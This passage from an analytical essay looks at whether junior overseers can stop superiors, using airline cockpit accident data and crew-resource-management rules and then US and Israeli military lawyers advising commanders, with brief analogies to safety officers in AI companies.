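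The last column deals with captains who take over when a flight is already in trouble. Becker and Ayton counted the captain as flying in such cases, for example when he took the controls after the first officer's landing bounced and then crashed the aircraft, and also whenever both pilots used the controls at once. When they reassigned all 107 of these cases to the first officer, the split was 490 to 351, or 58 to 42 per cent. That still differs significantly from an even split, but captains would not be overrepresented if they flew 58 per cent of the time, which the bird-strike data does not rule out. The reassignment goes somewhat too far, because the captain had been flying from the start in 13 of the cases.

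Captains may also fly the harder landings, because some airlines require it in poor weather and some captains choose to. Bird strikes can be used to estimate how often captains fly on average, but not how often they fly in dangerous conditions. The NTSB tried to allow for this by setting aside 22 accidents in which the weather, an error while taxiing or a takeover might have made the captain more likely to be at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 accidents about 0.4 per cent of the time. This is the best answer to the objection, although it rests on only 15 accidents. Becker and Ayton had far more events but made no similar allowance for weather.

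They also judged which events the crew could have prevented. Unpreventable events, such as bird strikes, should be divided between captains and first officers in the same proportion as the flights each of them flies. The captain was flying in 9 of the unpreventable hull losses and the first officer in 10, which suggests that they fly about equally often. But across all unpreventable events, the captain was flying in 45 of 71, or 63 per cent. Captains taking over the controls may have inflated that figure, but it is a further reason to think the true effect is smaller than the headline ratio.

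For the other 1,452 events, nobody knows who was flying. If the captain had been flying in only 38 per cent of them, the overall split would be equal. This could happen if reports tended to omit the pilots' roles when the first officer was flying, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

On balance, serious accidents probably do happen more often per flight when the captain flies, though by less than the raw counts imply.

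### Workload or reluctance?

A higher accident rate with the captain flying would still not prove that first officers are reluctant to stop captains. A 2018 review of 18 studies by Beveridge and colleagues, described in *Role Playing* (Werfelman, 2018), identified three possible causes: the captain has more to do when flying, the first officer has less expertise as a monitor, and the difference in status makes it harder for the first officer to speak up.

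Workload could explain the pattern even if junior monitors were not reluctant to speak up. A captain who is flying must control the aircraft while making the main decisions. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring. Jentsch and colleagues found that captains lost track of the situation more often, and made more decision errors, when they were flying.

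The NTSB's list of errors gives some evidence that junior monitors are reluctant to object. It found 70 failures to notice or challenge another crew member's mistake, in 31 of the 37 accidents. Poor decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach, made up 22 per cent of the crews' original errors but 40 per cent of those that nobody challenged. The NTSB suggests that a first officer may see questioning a captain's decision as a challenge to the captain's authority, whereas pointing out a forgotten switch is uncontroversial. But poor decisions are also harder to catch, because a captain who continues an unstable approach has not done anything new and there is no obvious moment to object. The investigators could not tell whether the silent monitors had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing.

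Monitoring captains did not do much better than monitoring first officers in these accidents. First officers committed 54 of the 70 failures, captains 10 and flight engineers 6. First officers were monitoring in 30 accidents and captains in 7, so first officers averaged roughly 1.8 failures per accident and captains 1.4. The comparison covers only flights that crashed or nearly did, so it cannot show whether monitoring captains more often stop a mistake in time.

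If status matters, the effect should be stronger when the first officer is younger. Becker (2024), in *Flight crew teamwork and decision-making*, checked this using the same accident data. First officers averaged 34.5 years old in events when the captain was flying and 39.1 when the first officer was flying. But Becker knew the ages of only 176 first officers, and the result also fits the other explanations. Younger first officers may be less skilled monitors, and captains may be less willing to let them fly a difficult landing.

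Becker also surveyed pilots about their own behaviour. About 20 per cent of 203 respondents agreed that they were sometimes reluctant to intervene when monitoring, even though it was necessary. First officers agreed more strongly than captains, averaging 2.7 against 2.0 on a five-point scale. This is the most direct evidence of reluctance, although pilots who volunteer for a safety survey may not be typical.

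Respondents who admitted to reluctance could give several reasons. They most often said that they did not want to intervene too early (38 answers), that they wanted to give the flying pilot a chance to correct the mistake (34), or that they did not want to spoil the working atmosphere (17). They rarely said that they did not feel sufficiently empowered (3). These pilots mostly thought they had the authority to intervene, so giving them more formal authority would probably change little.

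The survey also suggests that first officers have some reason to doubt that a colleague will comply when they call a go-around. Of 266 pilots, 32 said that a colleague had continued an approach after they had called a go-around, and 27 of the 32 had experienced this only as first officers. About 62 per cent of current captains had taken the controls, the strongest intervention, because of another pilot's unacceptable flying, compared with 16 per cent of current first officers. But first officers are often less experienced, so captains may have had more cause to intervene.

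### Letting the junior pilot fly

Airlines could avoid the problem of a junior monitor by having the first officer fly while the captain monitors. A procedure called the monitored approach does this during the part of the flight when most accidents occur. A 1992 account that Becker and Ayton cite describes a major European airline where the first officer flew from the start of the descent to the decision altitude, at which the crew must be able to see the runway or go around. This left the captain free to watch the whole situation.

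This arrangement addresses all three causes that Beveridge and colleagues identified. The captain has less to do, the more experienced pilot monitors, and nobody has to stop a superior, so airlines don't need to know which cause matters most. But if captains have more accidents mainly because they fly the harder landings, the arrangement would only move those landings to the first officer.

The simulator results suggest that the gain could be modest. Suppose that two pilots decide independently, each with the go-around rate for their rank and role in the first table, and that either can stop the approach. The crew would stop it 70 per cent of the time with the captain flying and 79 per cent with the first officer flying. This difference is much smaller than the gap between the two ranks of monitor because the captain can stop the approach in either role. Pilots in a real crew influence each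 other, so these figures are only illustrative.

Captains mostly take the controls from first officers rather than hand them over, although Jentsch and colleagues advised captains to consider letting first officers fly, and a 2004 report recommended handing over the controls when the workload became high. In Becker and Ayton's data, the captain took over from the first officer in 52 of the 55 announced changes of control, and in 16 of the 17 made when the aircraft had a technical fault or emergency. Becker and Ayton suggest that captains may not trust first officers to fly in difficult conditions, or may feel that the accountable person should be at the controls.

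Captains could lose their skill under a permanent switch because they would never fly. Becker and Ayton propose training both pilots to captain's standard and letting them exchange command as well as the controls, so that whoever monitors is always in command. This would be harder to copy in an AI company, where a safety officer usually checks a decision that a superior has already made. To do the same, the company would have to delegate the release decision to someone junior to the safety officer.

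The evidence for the monitored approach is still indirect. Becker and Ayton cite no comparison of accident rates between airlines that use it and airlines that don't, and they call for careful evaluation before the industry changes its rules.

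## When a subordinate objects, does the superior listen?

Once a junior pilot has objected, the outcome depends on the captain. On 27 March 1977, at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing on the same runway in low cloud. The KLM crew questioned their captain twice before the planes collided, killing 583 people.

The cockpit transcript in FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US aviation regulator, shows how a copilot objected to his captain. At the end of the runway, the copilot told the captain they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said he knew, and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, which was not permission to take off. While the copilot was still reading the route back, the captain opened the throttles. The copilot did not object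 again. He added "We are now at take-off", which the controller took to mean the aircraft was in position and waiting.

The controller told KLM to stand by, but Pan Am transmitted at the same moment, and the overlap caused a whistling noise in the KLM cockpit. The flight engineer then heard Pan Am say it would report when it was clear of the runway. About 21 seconds after the captain released the brakes, the engineer asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch this, so the engineer asked again, and the captain replied with an emphatic "Oh, yes". Nobody raised it again, and the aircraft collided about 13 seconds after the second question.

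Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), listed the captain's reply as one of four parts of the accident's fundamental cause. The investigators thought that his "great prestige" had perhaps kept the other two from objecting further. This is conjecture, because everyone aboard the KLM aircraft died. The engineer may simply have believed the answer, since an expert had confidently answered his factual question.

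The copilot's first warning stated plainly that something was missing, and the captain acted on it. We can't conclude from one accident that the wording made the difference. The captain was also under more pressure by the end, because visibility was getting worse and he faced prosecution under a new Dutch law if the crew exceeded their working hours.

### Warnings in 172 accidents

Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, looked for the same kind of exchange in cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries. They analyzed 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers, where a turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks.

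Research assistants coded a turn as safety voice if the speaker raised a possible danger or sounded concerned. Routine checklist items did not count. The assistants then scored how others responded within the next three turns.

| Response | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate action | 2 | The first officer says they can't reach any airport, and the captain tells him to declare an emergency |
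| Verbal agreement | 1 | The first officer doubts they can run up the engines much, and the captain agrees |
| No response | 0 | A flight engineer warns twice about low airspeed while the captain looks for a light on the ground |
| Disagreement | −1 | The first officer says they look high, and the captain says it's fine now |

Crews raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, in one of which a bomb had destroyed the aircraft. On average, 14 per cent of turns contained a warning. The average response scored 0.89, close to the score for verbal agreement. Every response was favourable in 82 accidents, and listening was repeatedly poor in 33.

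Many aircraft crashed even though the captain listened. On one US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked on the number of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew reacted too late and 24 people died. On a Scandinavian Airlines flight, the first officer reported engine trouble several times and the crew recognised it, but ice had already damaged the engines.

Noort and colleagues also report that juniors were heeded less than captains, but the evidence is shaky. They give a p-value of 0.002, meaning chance alone would produce such a large gap about twice in a thousand samples. But the test statistic printed beside it, F(1, 229) = 1.345, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25. At least one figure must be wrong, and a reader can't tell which. The team described its public dataset in *Cockpit voice recorder transcript data* (2021), so others could rerun the comparison.

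The coding is also uncertain. Noort and colleagues checked agreement between coders on only two transcripts, containing 291 turns. Agreement was good (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they reported it only for voice, not for listening.

### Mentioning a hazard and stopping the flight

Crews in the transcript study almost always spoke up, yet only 3 of 15 monitoring first officers in the simulator study called a go-around. Both findings can hold because mentioning a hazard is a much smaller step than calling off a landing. A first officer who read out the tailwind with concern and said no more would count as speaking up in the transcript study and as letting the approach continue in the simulator study.

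The transcript study also counted warnings by captains, so a crew could count as having "spoken up" even if the first officer said nothing. But Noort and colleagues found no overall difference in how often juniors and captains raised hazards. Juniors may be about as willing as captains to mention a danger, but much less willing to demand that the captain do something about it.

Even when a subordinate asks to stop, the superior may respond too late. On Aeroflot flight 9981, the co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing. The captain first asked why, and by the time he agreed, it was too late.

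The sample contains only accidents, so it cannot show how often warnings work. If a first officer speaks up and the captain corrects the mistake, there is usually no accident to study. Someone gave a warning in 170 of the accidents and no one did in 2, a ratio of 85 to 1. If warnings made no difference to the risk of a crash, crews would also have spoken up on 85 hazardous flights for every one on which they stayed silent. If a warning cut the risk to a tenth, that ratio would be 850 to 1. Either ratio is possible, because a single remark by anyone in the cockpit counts as a warning.

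### Agreeing without acting

Another weakness of the scoring is that it gives 1 to a captain who says "yes" and changes nothing, and −1 to one who correctly rejects a mistaken warning. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) studied 45 transcripts from crashes and near misses and proposed instead that good listeners engage with a concern, whether or not they agree with it.

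*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (2025) turns this idea into a coding scheme with six responses.

| Type of response | Response | What the listener does |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Implementing | Acts on the concern or passes it to the right person |
| Action | Declining | Rejects a request that is mistaken or can't be carried out |
| Sensemaking | Questioning | Asks what the speaker means or wants |
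| Sensemaking | Elaborating | Adds to the team's understanding of the situation |
| Non-engagement | Dismissing | Ignores the concern or brushes it aside |
| Non-engagement | Token listening | Agrees, but acts as if nobody had spoken |

It is token listening when a vice-president thanks the safety officer for a memo but keeps the release date without looking into the concern. A company that counts acknowledged objections would record this as a success.

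Three coders who applied the scheme to 110 transcripts agreed well overall, scoring 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But they differed noticeably in how often they recorded declining, dismissing and token listening, all of which were rare. These categories separate a superior who has good reasons for rejecting an objection from one who isn't listening. Coders may also need to know how the flight ended to classify a reply. At Tenerife, the captain's "Oh, yes" would have been a correct answer to a mistaken worry if the runway had been clear.

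The scheme also records what happens after a poor response, when the speaker may escalate or a third person may amplify the concern. The crew of Air Canada flight 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting, thinking it was the runway. When they asked about lights on the runway, the controller assured them it was clear. Then a pilot in one of the waiting aircraft said on the radio that flight 759 was over the taxiway, and the controller told the crew to abandon the landing. At Tenerife, the copilot could have amplified the engineer's question, but he stayed silent.

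There is some evidence that listening makes incidents less severe. In *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) used the scheme on 412 incidents and found that listening had this effect by helping crews regain an accurate picture of their situation.

### From a hint to taking control

Since the early 1980s, airlines have tried to get subordinates to speak up and superiors to listen through crew resource management, which is training in communication and teamwork. According to the UK aviation regulator's handbook, *CAP 737* (2016), one early aim was to reduce authority gradients by encouraging first officers to speak up and captains to involve them in decisions. The FAA's guidance, *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), notes that US airlines must provide this training.

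Some training teaches graded challenge, in which the junior starts gently and becomes more direct if nothing changes. One version is called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Nautical Institute's *PACE Model* applies it to ships, with the example of a third officer who begins by asking why a sailor is about to enter a tank before anyone has tested the air inside. At Tenerife the four steps might have sounded like this:

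1. **Probe:** "Is he not clear, then?"
2. **Alert:** "If he's still on the runway, we'll hit him."
3. **Challenge:** "We should stop until the tower confirms."
4. **Emergency:** "Stop now."

Only the first line is real. A probe carries little risk for the subordinate because it can pass for a request for information, but the superior can answer it and move on. Going through the steps also takes time, and the engineer at Tenerife had 15 seconds between his first question and the collision.

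If the captain still doesn't respond, some airlines let the first officer take over. *Recommendation 15-10* (2015), which an industry committee wrote for the FAA, gives an example in which the flying pilot ignores two challenges in a row. The monitoring pilot then announces "I have control, going around" and abandons the landing. One airline manual, *Standard Operating Procedures*, gives the first officer the fixed phrase "Captain you must listen, go around." Once the first officer has said it, the captain must go around unless that would be more dangerous than landing. If the captain doesn't respond, the first officer treats the captain as incapacitated and takes control.

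Such rules make the junior officer's decision easier. Taking control from a captain normally implies that the captain is incompetent, but under these rules a first officer only has to decide whether the captain has responded.

First Air flight 6560, which crashed in 2011 while approaching Resolute Bay in northern Canada, shows what can happen without a clear rule. The autopilot had stopped following the radio beam to the runway, probably without either pilot noticing. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A11H0002*, the first officer made five statements in 17 seconds about drifting to the right. The captain acknowledged the first, then made two remarks suggesting that he thought the autopilot was tracking properly. A compass error had made it look as if the aircraft was heading back on course.

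The first officer also suggested a go-around. Investigators quoted in Canadian Aviator's *Cockpit Confusion Preceded First Air Crash* judged that the suggestion was "not sufficiently assertive". The captain eventually ordered a go-around, but too late. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators thought the first officer probably felt inhibited because he had no clear procedure for moving "from an advisory role to taking control".

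A takeover rule might not have saved the flight. The forum post *The company’s two-communication rule in the FOM*, which appears to reproduce part of the Canadian report, describes other accidents in which the company had such a rule but the first officer did not take control. Likely reasons include unclear wording, difficulty recognising that a captain was incapacitated, and reluctance to take such a drastic step.

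The captains at Tenerife and Resolute Bay both answered their crews, so a rule that the first officer takes control only when the captain is silent might not have covered either case. The FAA committee also mentions a better rule, under which the first officer takes control if the flying pilot has made no correction after two challenges. A captain then can't keep control by agreeing and carrying on, but the first officer has to judge whether the captain's correction is adequate, which is harder than noticing silence.

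The committee advises airlines to write these policies before they train anyone, because training is unlikely to work unless pilots know what behaviour the airline expects. Flight Safety Foundation reports that US accident investigators recommended training exercises that teach first officers to be assertive and captains to support them, after a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach.

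Reducing the gradient can go too far. *CAP 737* describes a first officer who damaged an aircraft while landing in a strong crosswind. Both pilots had wished the captain were flying, but neither said so. The handbook suggests that the captain may have held back because he felt he lacked the authority to take over, or because he put the first officer's turn to fly ahead of his own judgement.

### Did the training make captains listen?

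Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after 1981, roughly when the training began. They report that listening improved but that crews raised fewer hazards, when they had expected crews to raise more. The share of speaking turns containing a warning fell by about 0.7 percentage points a year over the whole period.

The fall in voice is statistically clear, but the overall improvement in listening is not. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for listening, but its test statistic implies about 0.20, the same kind of mismatch as in the figures for rank. The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that listening improved among airlines from countries with low power distance (the extent to which people accept unequal power as normal). The fall in voice was also especially steep among these airlines.

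Power distance also affected who spoke. When a country scored 50 points higher on the index, about half its range, juniors' odds of raising a hazard were about a third lower and captains' odds were about a third higher. But captains in high power distance countries did not respond noticeably worse when juniors spoke. The measure is crude because Noort and colleagues gave each crew the 2015 score of the country where its airline was registered, even for accidents in the 1960s and for pilots who may have come from elsewhere.

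They suggest that better listening may have made repeated warnings unnecessary. This is plausible, but in their data juniors spoke up more in accidents where others listened well. That link was weak, explaining about 4 per cent of the variation.

Another of their explanations is that training prevented the accidents that good communication can prevent. More of the remaining accidents might then be ones where the crew had little chance to notice the danger, or where the captain listened but could do nothing. If so, changes in the accident records are weak evidence of how crews behave on ordinary flights.

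The fall in how often juniors spoke up may also be partly an artefact. Flight engineers gradually disappeared from cockpits, which left fewer juniors to speak. If newer transcripts include more routine conversation, the share of turns containing a warning would fall even if crews gave just as many warnings. Airlines adopted the training at different times, so comparing the years before and after 1981 can't separate its effect from that of other changes in the same period.

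A randomised trial can avoid these problems. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues ran one in simulated surgery in 2014, varying the senior surgeon's behaviour while rank stayed fixed. Noort and colleagues cite it as evidence that juniors speak up more readily when a leader encourages them or uses inclusive language. Rank cannot explain that difference, so superiors can make it easier to object without giving up any formal authority. The result does not show whether the surgeon then changes course.

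## How far can a military lawyer restrain the commander?

A military lawyer who thinks an air strike would be illegal can object, explain why and take the matter to a more senior lawyer, but the commander decides whether to order it. The lawyer has no equivalent of the power that some airlines give a first officer to take the controls from a captain who ignores every warning.

International law requires little beyond making legal advice available to commanders. Under Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states must make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on how the treaties apply and what to teach the troops about them. The article does not specify how senior an adviser must be, which decisions need advice, or what happens if the commander rejects it. The United States never ratified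 the Protocol, but it assigns military lawyers, called judge advocates or JAGs, to units at almost every level of command, according to Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*.

Baker and colleagues, three of whom are retired senior military lawyers, sum up the relationship as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". They add that the commander may choose only between lawful options. But the lawyer's opinion doesn't settle whether a strike is lawful. A commander who disagrees with it can go ahead, and may learn who was right only if someone investigates afterwards.

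The commander is accountable for the decision whatever the lawyer advised. This gives the lawyer some leverage, because a commander who ignored a recorded warning will find it harder to argue later that the mistake was reasonable. But the commander's accountability also weakens one of the lawyer's reasons to object, the fear of being blamed for staying silent. Cohen (2025) points out in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that judge advocates are unlikely to face legal liability for a commander's unlawful decision, though he thinks they share the moral responsibility.

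### When "no legal objection" becomes permission

A lawyer who considers a strike lawful typically answers "no legal objection". This means only that the lawyer knows of no rule against the strike, which could still be unwise, but commanders may hear it as approval. Cohen, an Army captain who was studying law when he wrote his article, reports that commanders must tick certain boxes before ordering a drone strike, including one for the lawyer's approval. The advisory role then works like a consent requirement, because the strike waits until the lawyer has answered. But the lawyer's power comes from the procedure, and whoever wrote the procedure can change it.

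Craig Jones, a geographer who has interviewed military lawyers about targeting, wrote in a passage quoted by Cohen that commanders want "something approximating permission, or even psychological and moral support". A retired Army major told Cohen that the public is much more willing to defer to a tough decision if "the lawyer said it was ok". Commanders therefore have a reason to seek the lawyer's agreement, which gives the lawyer real authority, but they also have a reason to pressure the lawyer to agree.

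Cohen illustrates the pressure with a fictional scene, loosely based on his own observations and on the experiences of Eric Liddick, who has written about advising on strikes. A judge advocate, four months into a deployment, wakes to a pager and hurries to the operations centre. A drone camera shows a man near a small building. More than a hundred people have a personal stake in killing him, and the commander asks, "Can I kill him?" The lawyer thinks the man is slightly too close to the building. The commander insists that the team has taken precautions and the strike will be precise enough to avoid the building.

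The commander in this scene asks the lawyer for the benefit of the doubt in a borderline case, not for a lie. The commander's team supplies the facts, and the lawyer can't easily check them after missing the last few hours of the operation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who is this uninformed tends to approve. The lawyer also has no formal power to refuse. More lawyers may be in this position as AI systems help to select targets.

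### How far the adviser is below the commander

American officers' pay grades run from O-1 for the most junior to O-10 for a four-star general or admiral. A statute sets the grade of the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. The table lists typical grades for the other advisers.

| Level | Officer who receives the advice | Usual legal adviser | Grades between them |
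|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Chairman (O-10) | Brigadier general or equivalent (O-7) | 3 |
| Combatant command, which covers a region or function | General or admiral (O-10) | Colonel or Navy captain (O-6) | 4 |
| Army corps | Lieutenant general (O-9) | Colonel (O-6) | 3 |
| Army division | Major general (O-8) | Lieutenant colonel (O-5) | 3 |
| Army brigade | Colonel (O-6) | Major (O-4) | 2 |

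The lawyer ranks well below the commander at every level, and the gap is no smaller at the top. Many military lawyers are also fairly junior within the armed forces. The Department of the Air Force (2025), in its annual report to Congress on military justice, counted about 1,235 judge advocates on active duty, roughly three-quarters of them majors or below.

A junior lawyer can partly close this gap by calling a senior one. The brigade's lawyer can consult the division's lawyer, who advises the brigade commander's own superior. If the division's lawyer agrees and persuades the general, the general can order the brigade commander to stop. This is the closest that most judge advocates come to a veto, but it depends on two other people and takes time. It can also damage the lawyer's relationship with the commander; Cohen warns that commanders may see a lawyer who seeks outside help as subversive,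 even though Army rules tell lawyers to consult their legal superiors about ethical problems.

### The Army rating chain

The commander also influences the lawyer's career. Cohen describes how the Army evaluates a judge advocate who advises a unit on military operations:

1. The lawyer is the *rated officer*. In the first 30 days of the rating period, a superior called the *rater* meets the lawyer to discuss duties and set goals.
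2. The rater assesses the lawyer's performance. The rater is normally the Staff Judge Advocate, the senior lawyer on the base.
3. The *senior rater*, who is the commander of the unit, assesses the lawyer's potential. The commander ticks "Highly Qualified" if it is in line with that of most officers of the same rank, or "Most Qualified" if it is higher.
4. The Army stores the report permanently in the lawyer's file.
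5. A *promotion board* compares the files of officers who are due for promotion. David Tier, an Army major whom Cohen cites, argued in 2015 that boards look almost exclusively at the ticked boxes.
6. According to Cohen, the Army forces officers to retire if they come up for promotion without one "Most Qualified" mark or several "Highly Qualified" ones.

The commander who heard the objection also completes what may be the most important part of the lawyer's evaluation report. He can give a lower rating without writing anything critical. If he ticks "Highly Qualified" instead of "Most Qualified", the lawyer gets the same mark as most officers, and it would be very hard to prove that the objection was the reason.

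Being rated by another lawyer gives a judge advocate only limited protection, because a senior commander normally evaluates the Staff Judge Advocate as well. A judge advocate who asks a supervising lawyer for ethical advice is therefore often asking someone who also advises a commander and depends on one for promotion.

This evidence shows that a commander can punish an objection, but not how often it happens. Cohen claims that superiors actively reward subservience, but his main source is Tier's opinion piece about Army officers in general. Cohen cites no study comparing the evaluations of lawyers who objected and lawyers who didn't. His scene in the operations centre is invented, and his earlier posts were in engineering units, so he saw the lawyers' work from outside.

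Some commanders say they value legal advice. Baker and colleagues quote General David Petraeus, who commanded coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, as saying "You can never have enough lawyers." Former NATO commander Philip Breedlove said one of the first things he needed in any new command was a relationship of complete trust with a judge advocate. Generals are unlikely to say in public that they punish candid lawyers, so these statements are weak evidence too. A better test would compare how often judge advocates object when commanders evaluate them with how often similar ones object when only lawyers evaluate them.

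Cohen proposes that only senior lawyers should evaluate judge advocates who advise on operations. A 1968 law already forbids commanders to evaluate military judges on their work as judges. He concedes that his reform might make lawyers less responsive to commanders and lead units to see them as outsiders. He accepts these risks because he expects professionals to serve their commander well whoever evaluates them.

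The illustrative figures for the junior overseer show why the second risk matters. Cutting the personal penalty for objecting from 30 to 5 lowered the threshold for objecting from 80 to 30 per cent. If the commander trusted an outsider less, and the chance of a stop holding fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The lawyer would still object more readily than before the reform, but each objection would be only half as likely to succeed. The reform would therefore prevent more unlawful strikes only if the lawyer objected to more than twice as many of them.

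### What the interviews add

In *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, law professor Laura Dickinson used interviews with American military lawyers to study how they influence decisions in the field. She concluded that these lawyers seem most likely to encourage legal compliance when they work alongside troops, are committed to the rules they apply, belong to a separate professional hierarchy, and have some way to reward compliance or penalise violations.

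Working alongside the troops helps because the lawyer hears about a strike while the plan is still easy to change. Cohen notes that judge advocates advise on the choice of munition, the timing of an attack, the risk of casualties and whether to wait for better intelligence. A lawyer who suggests a smaller bomb during planning may not need to oppose the strike later. The number of strikes that lawyers block could therefore greatly understate their influence. The same is true of the risk manager in Landier and colleagues' model, who changed the trader's choices before refusing anything.

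Presence also builds trust, and a commander who trusts the lawyer is more likely to accept an unwelcome answer. The separate hierarchy gives the lawyer someone other than the commander to consult and, if it controls evaluations, to impress. Dickinson's findings therefore support part of Cohen's proposal, but they also suggest that an independent lawyer would be less effective if remote.

The main weakness of such interviews is that lawyers are describing their own influence. They may remember the strikes they changed better than the ones they let pass, and they cannot know what the commander would have done without them.

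Jones's research is less reassuring. According to Cohen, Jones reports that commanders sometimes tell lawyers who give unwelcome advice to "stay in their lane". Jones also argues that, as well as restraining commanders, lawyers make strikes possible by showing how to carry them out within the law. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes when introducing a review of Jones's book on military lawyers that people often imagine the law of armed conflict as a moderating force. The same lawyer could both moderate a strike and make it possible. For example, a lawyer who moves a strike to an hour when the street is empty protects civilians and also helps the strike go ahead.

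The lawyer risks gradually adopting the unit's aims. Liddick, as Cohen quotes him, compares some units to an "unstoppable train" and describes lawyers who win acceptance by deferring to the unit's wish to carry out lethal missions. The pressure goes beyond fear of a bad evaluation, because the lawyer lives with these people, wants to belong, and knows that a missed target might later kill some of them.

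Military lawyers may also share more of the commander's outlook than an outsider would expect. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, argues that they start from military necessity and assume that the law must accommodate it, whereas humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and human rights. The two groups systematically disagree about what particular rules mean. A judge advocate who neither fears the commander nor defers to him could therefore still approve a strike that a humanitarian lawyer would reject. Luban's argument doesn't establish which group reads the law correctly, but if the military reading is too permissive, protecting judge advocates' careers would do little to correct it.

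Commanders listen to lawyers who share their aims, but those lawyers also have fewer reasons to object. If an army appoints a lawyer who shares the commander's outlook, the commander may accept nearly all of the lawyer's advice because it nearly always approves what the commander wants to do.

A separate hierarchy also helps only if the people at the top support the objection. In January 2003, judge advocates complained about interrogation techniques that they considered morally and legally objectionable. As Cohen recounts, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld responded by setting up a working group to review the techniques. The group's lawyers did not disapprove them, and instead followed the permissive approach of the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer. Other lawyers, rather than a field commander, defeated the objection. The people at the top can also be removed, as when the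 Defense Secretary dismissed senior military lawyers in 2025.

### Israel's separate legal chain

Israel has gone further than the United States in separating military lawyers from commanders. Legal advisers in the Israel Defense Forces belong to the Military Advocate General's Corps and answer to its head, the Military Advocate General, not to the commanders they advise. The Military Advocate General is usually a major general, one rank below the chief of the general staff, and takes guidance on legal questions from the civilian Attorney General rather than the chief of staff. The Israeli military treats the corps's legal rulings as binding.

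On paper, an Israeli adviser's "no" is closer to a veto than an American judge advocate's, because the commander does not write the adviser's evaluation and the head of the corps is only one rank below the top. But the head of the corps, the Military Advocate General, also runs the military prosecution service, so the same office can approve an operation and later decide whether to prosecute the soldiers who carried it out. This gives the office a reason not to find fault with its own advice.

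It is hard to tell whether giving military lawyers a separate chain of command makes Israeli commanders more restrained. Israel and the United States fight different wars under different rules of engagement, and neither publishes a full record of the strikes its lawyers opposed. The separate chain also doesn't remove the problem Luban describes, because a whole corps of lawyers can share the army's view of what is necessary.

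### Taking the decision away from the commander

The United States has given military lawyers binding power over one kind of decision, whether to prosecute certain crimes. Commanders, who usually had little or no legal training, used to decide whether a soldier accused of rape would face a court-martial, with advice from a judge advocate. In 2021 an independent commission found that too many commanders had failed to respond fairly to sexual misconduct. Victims, other service members and the public reported little trust in commanders.

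Congress responded that year by creating Offices of Special Trial Counsel, staffed by specialist military prosecutors. *Sexual assault prosecutions officially out of the chain of command* (Myers, 2023) reported that these offices took over the charging decisions for a range of serious crimes on 28 December 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Office of Special Trial Counsel releases year in review* lists 14 categories of offence, including most sex crimes and domestic violence. The prosecutors can bring charges or hand the case back to the commander.

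This is stronger than a veto because the commander no longer makes the decision. A commander who wants to protect a valued sergeant cannot wear the lawyer down or hold the decision against the lawyer in an evaluation. The change also restrains commanders who are too severe. Cohen notes that some may have wanted to "make an example" of a suspect when their lawyers thought the evidence was too weak.

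The prosecutors did not need high rank for this. In the Air Force most are captains or majors, according to the Department of the Air Force. They report to district chiefs, generally lieutenant colonels, who report to the lead special trial counsel. The lead is a brigadier general who answers directly to the Secretary of the Air Force, a civilian. The department also says that its defence lawyers, who are generally captains, can argue fully for their clients regardless of rank, and that they have a reporting chain separate from the bases they support. That is the department's own assessment, but it suggests that the right reporting line can make up for low rank.

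Moving the decision from commanders to lawyers would be much harder for air strikes than for prosecutions. A prosecutor can spend weeks on a file, while a commander may have only minutes to decide on a strike. The commander is also responsible for the troops who may die if a strike does not happen, and a lawyer making the decision would not have that responsibility.

### How independent are the new prosecutors?

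The new prosecutors are independent of commanders, but a service secretary can still remove them. In December 2023, weeks before the offices took over charging decisions, the Secretary of the Army removed the Army's first lead special trial counsel. The Secretary had learned of a decade-old email in which the officer criticised how the response to sexual assault was developing, and cited "a loss of trust and confidence". The Military Justice Review Panel's *Ensuring Office of the Special Trial Counsel Prosecutorial Independence* (2025) took no position on whether the removal was justified, but objected that the Secretary had followed no apparent procedure. By contrast, a military judge accused of misconduct is entitled to notice and a hearing.

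The Military Justice Review Panel found a second gap, in the rules against unlawful command influence, which means pressuring people involved in a court-martial to reach a particular outcome. Congress removed the commander from the prosecutor's rating chain and put a civilian secretary, who is a political appointee, at the top of it. But some of the rules against unlawful influence apply only to people subject to military law, and the secretaries usually are not. Nothing in the main article of military law on the subject stops a secretary from lowering a lead counsel's rating because of a charging decision.

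The panel recommended a formal removal procedure and a rule that would bind the secretaries, the Secretary of Defense and the President. It also asked Congress to consider having each service's top military lawyer supervise the lead counsel, partly because a secretary may know little about a prosecutor's duties. The prosecutors' offices already depend on these top lawyers for staff and money, so a superior who cannot overrule a prosecutor could still leave the office short of people. The Department of the Air Force reports that its top military lawyer assigns the prosecutors, and that budget cuts in 2025 kept its legal branch from receiving extra funds meant for the office.

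### Results so far

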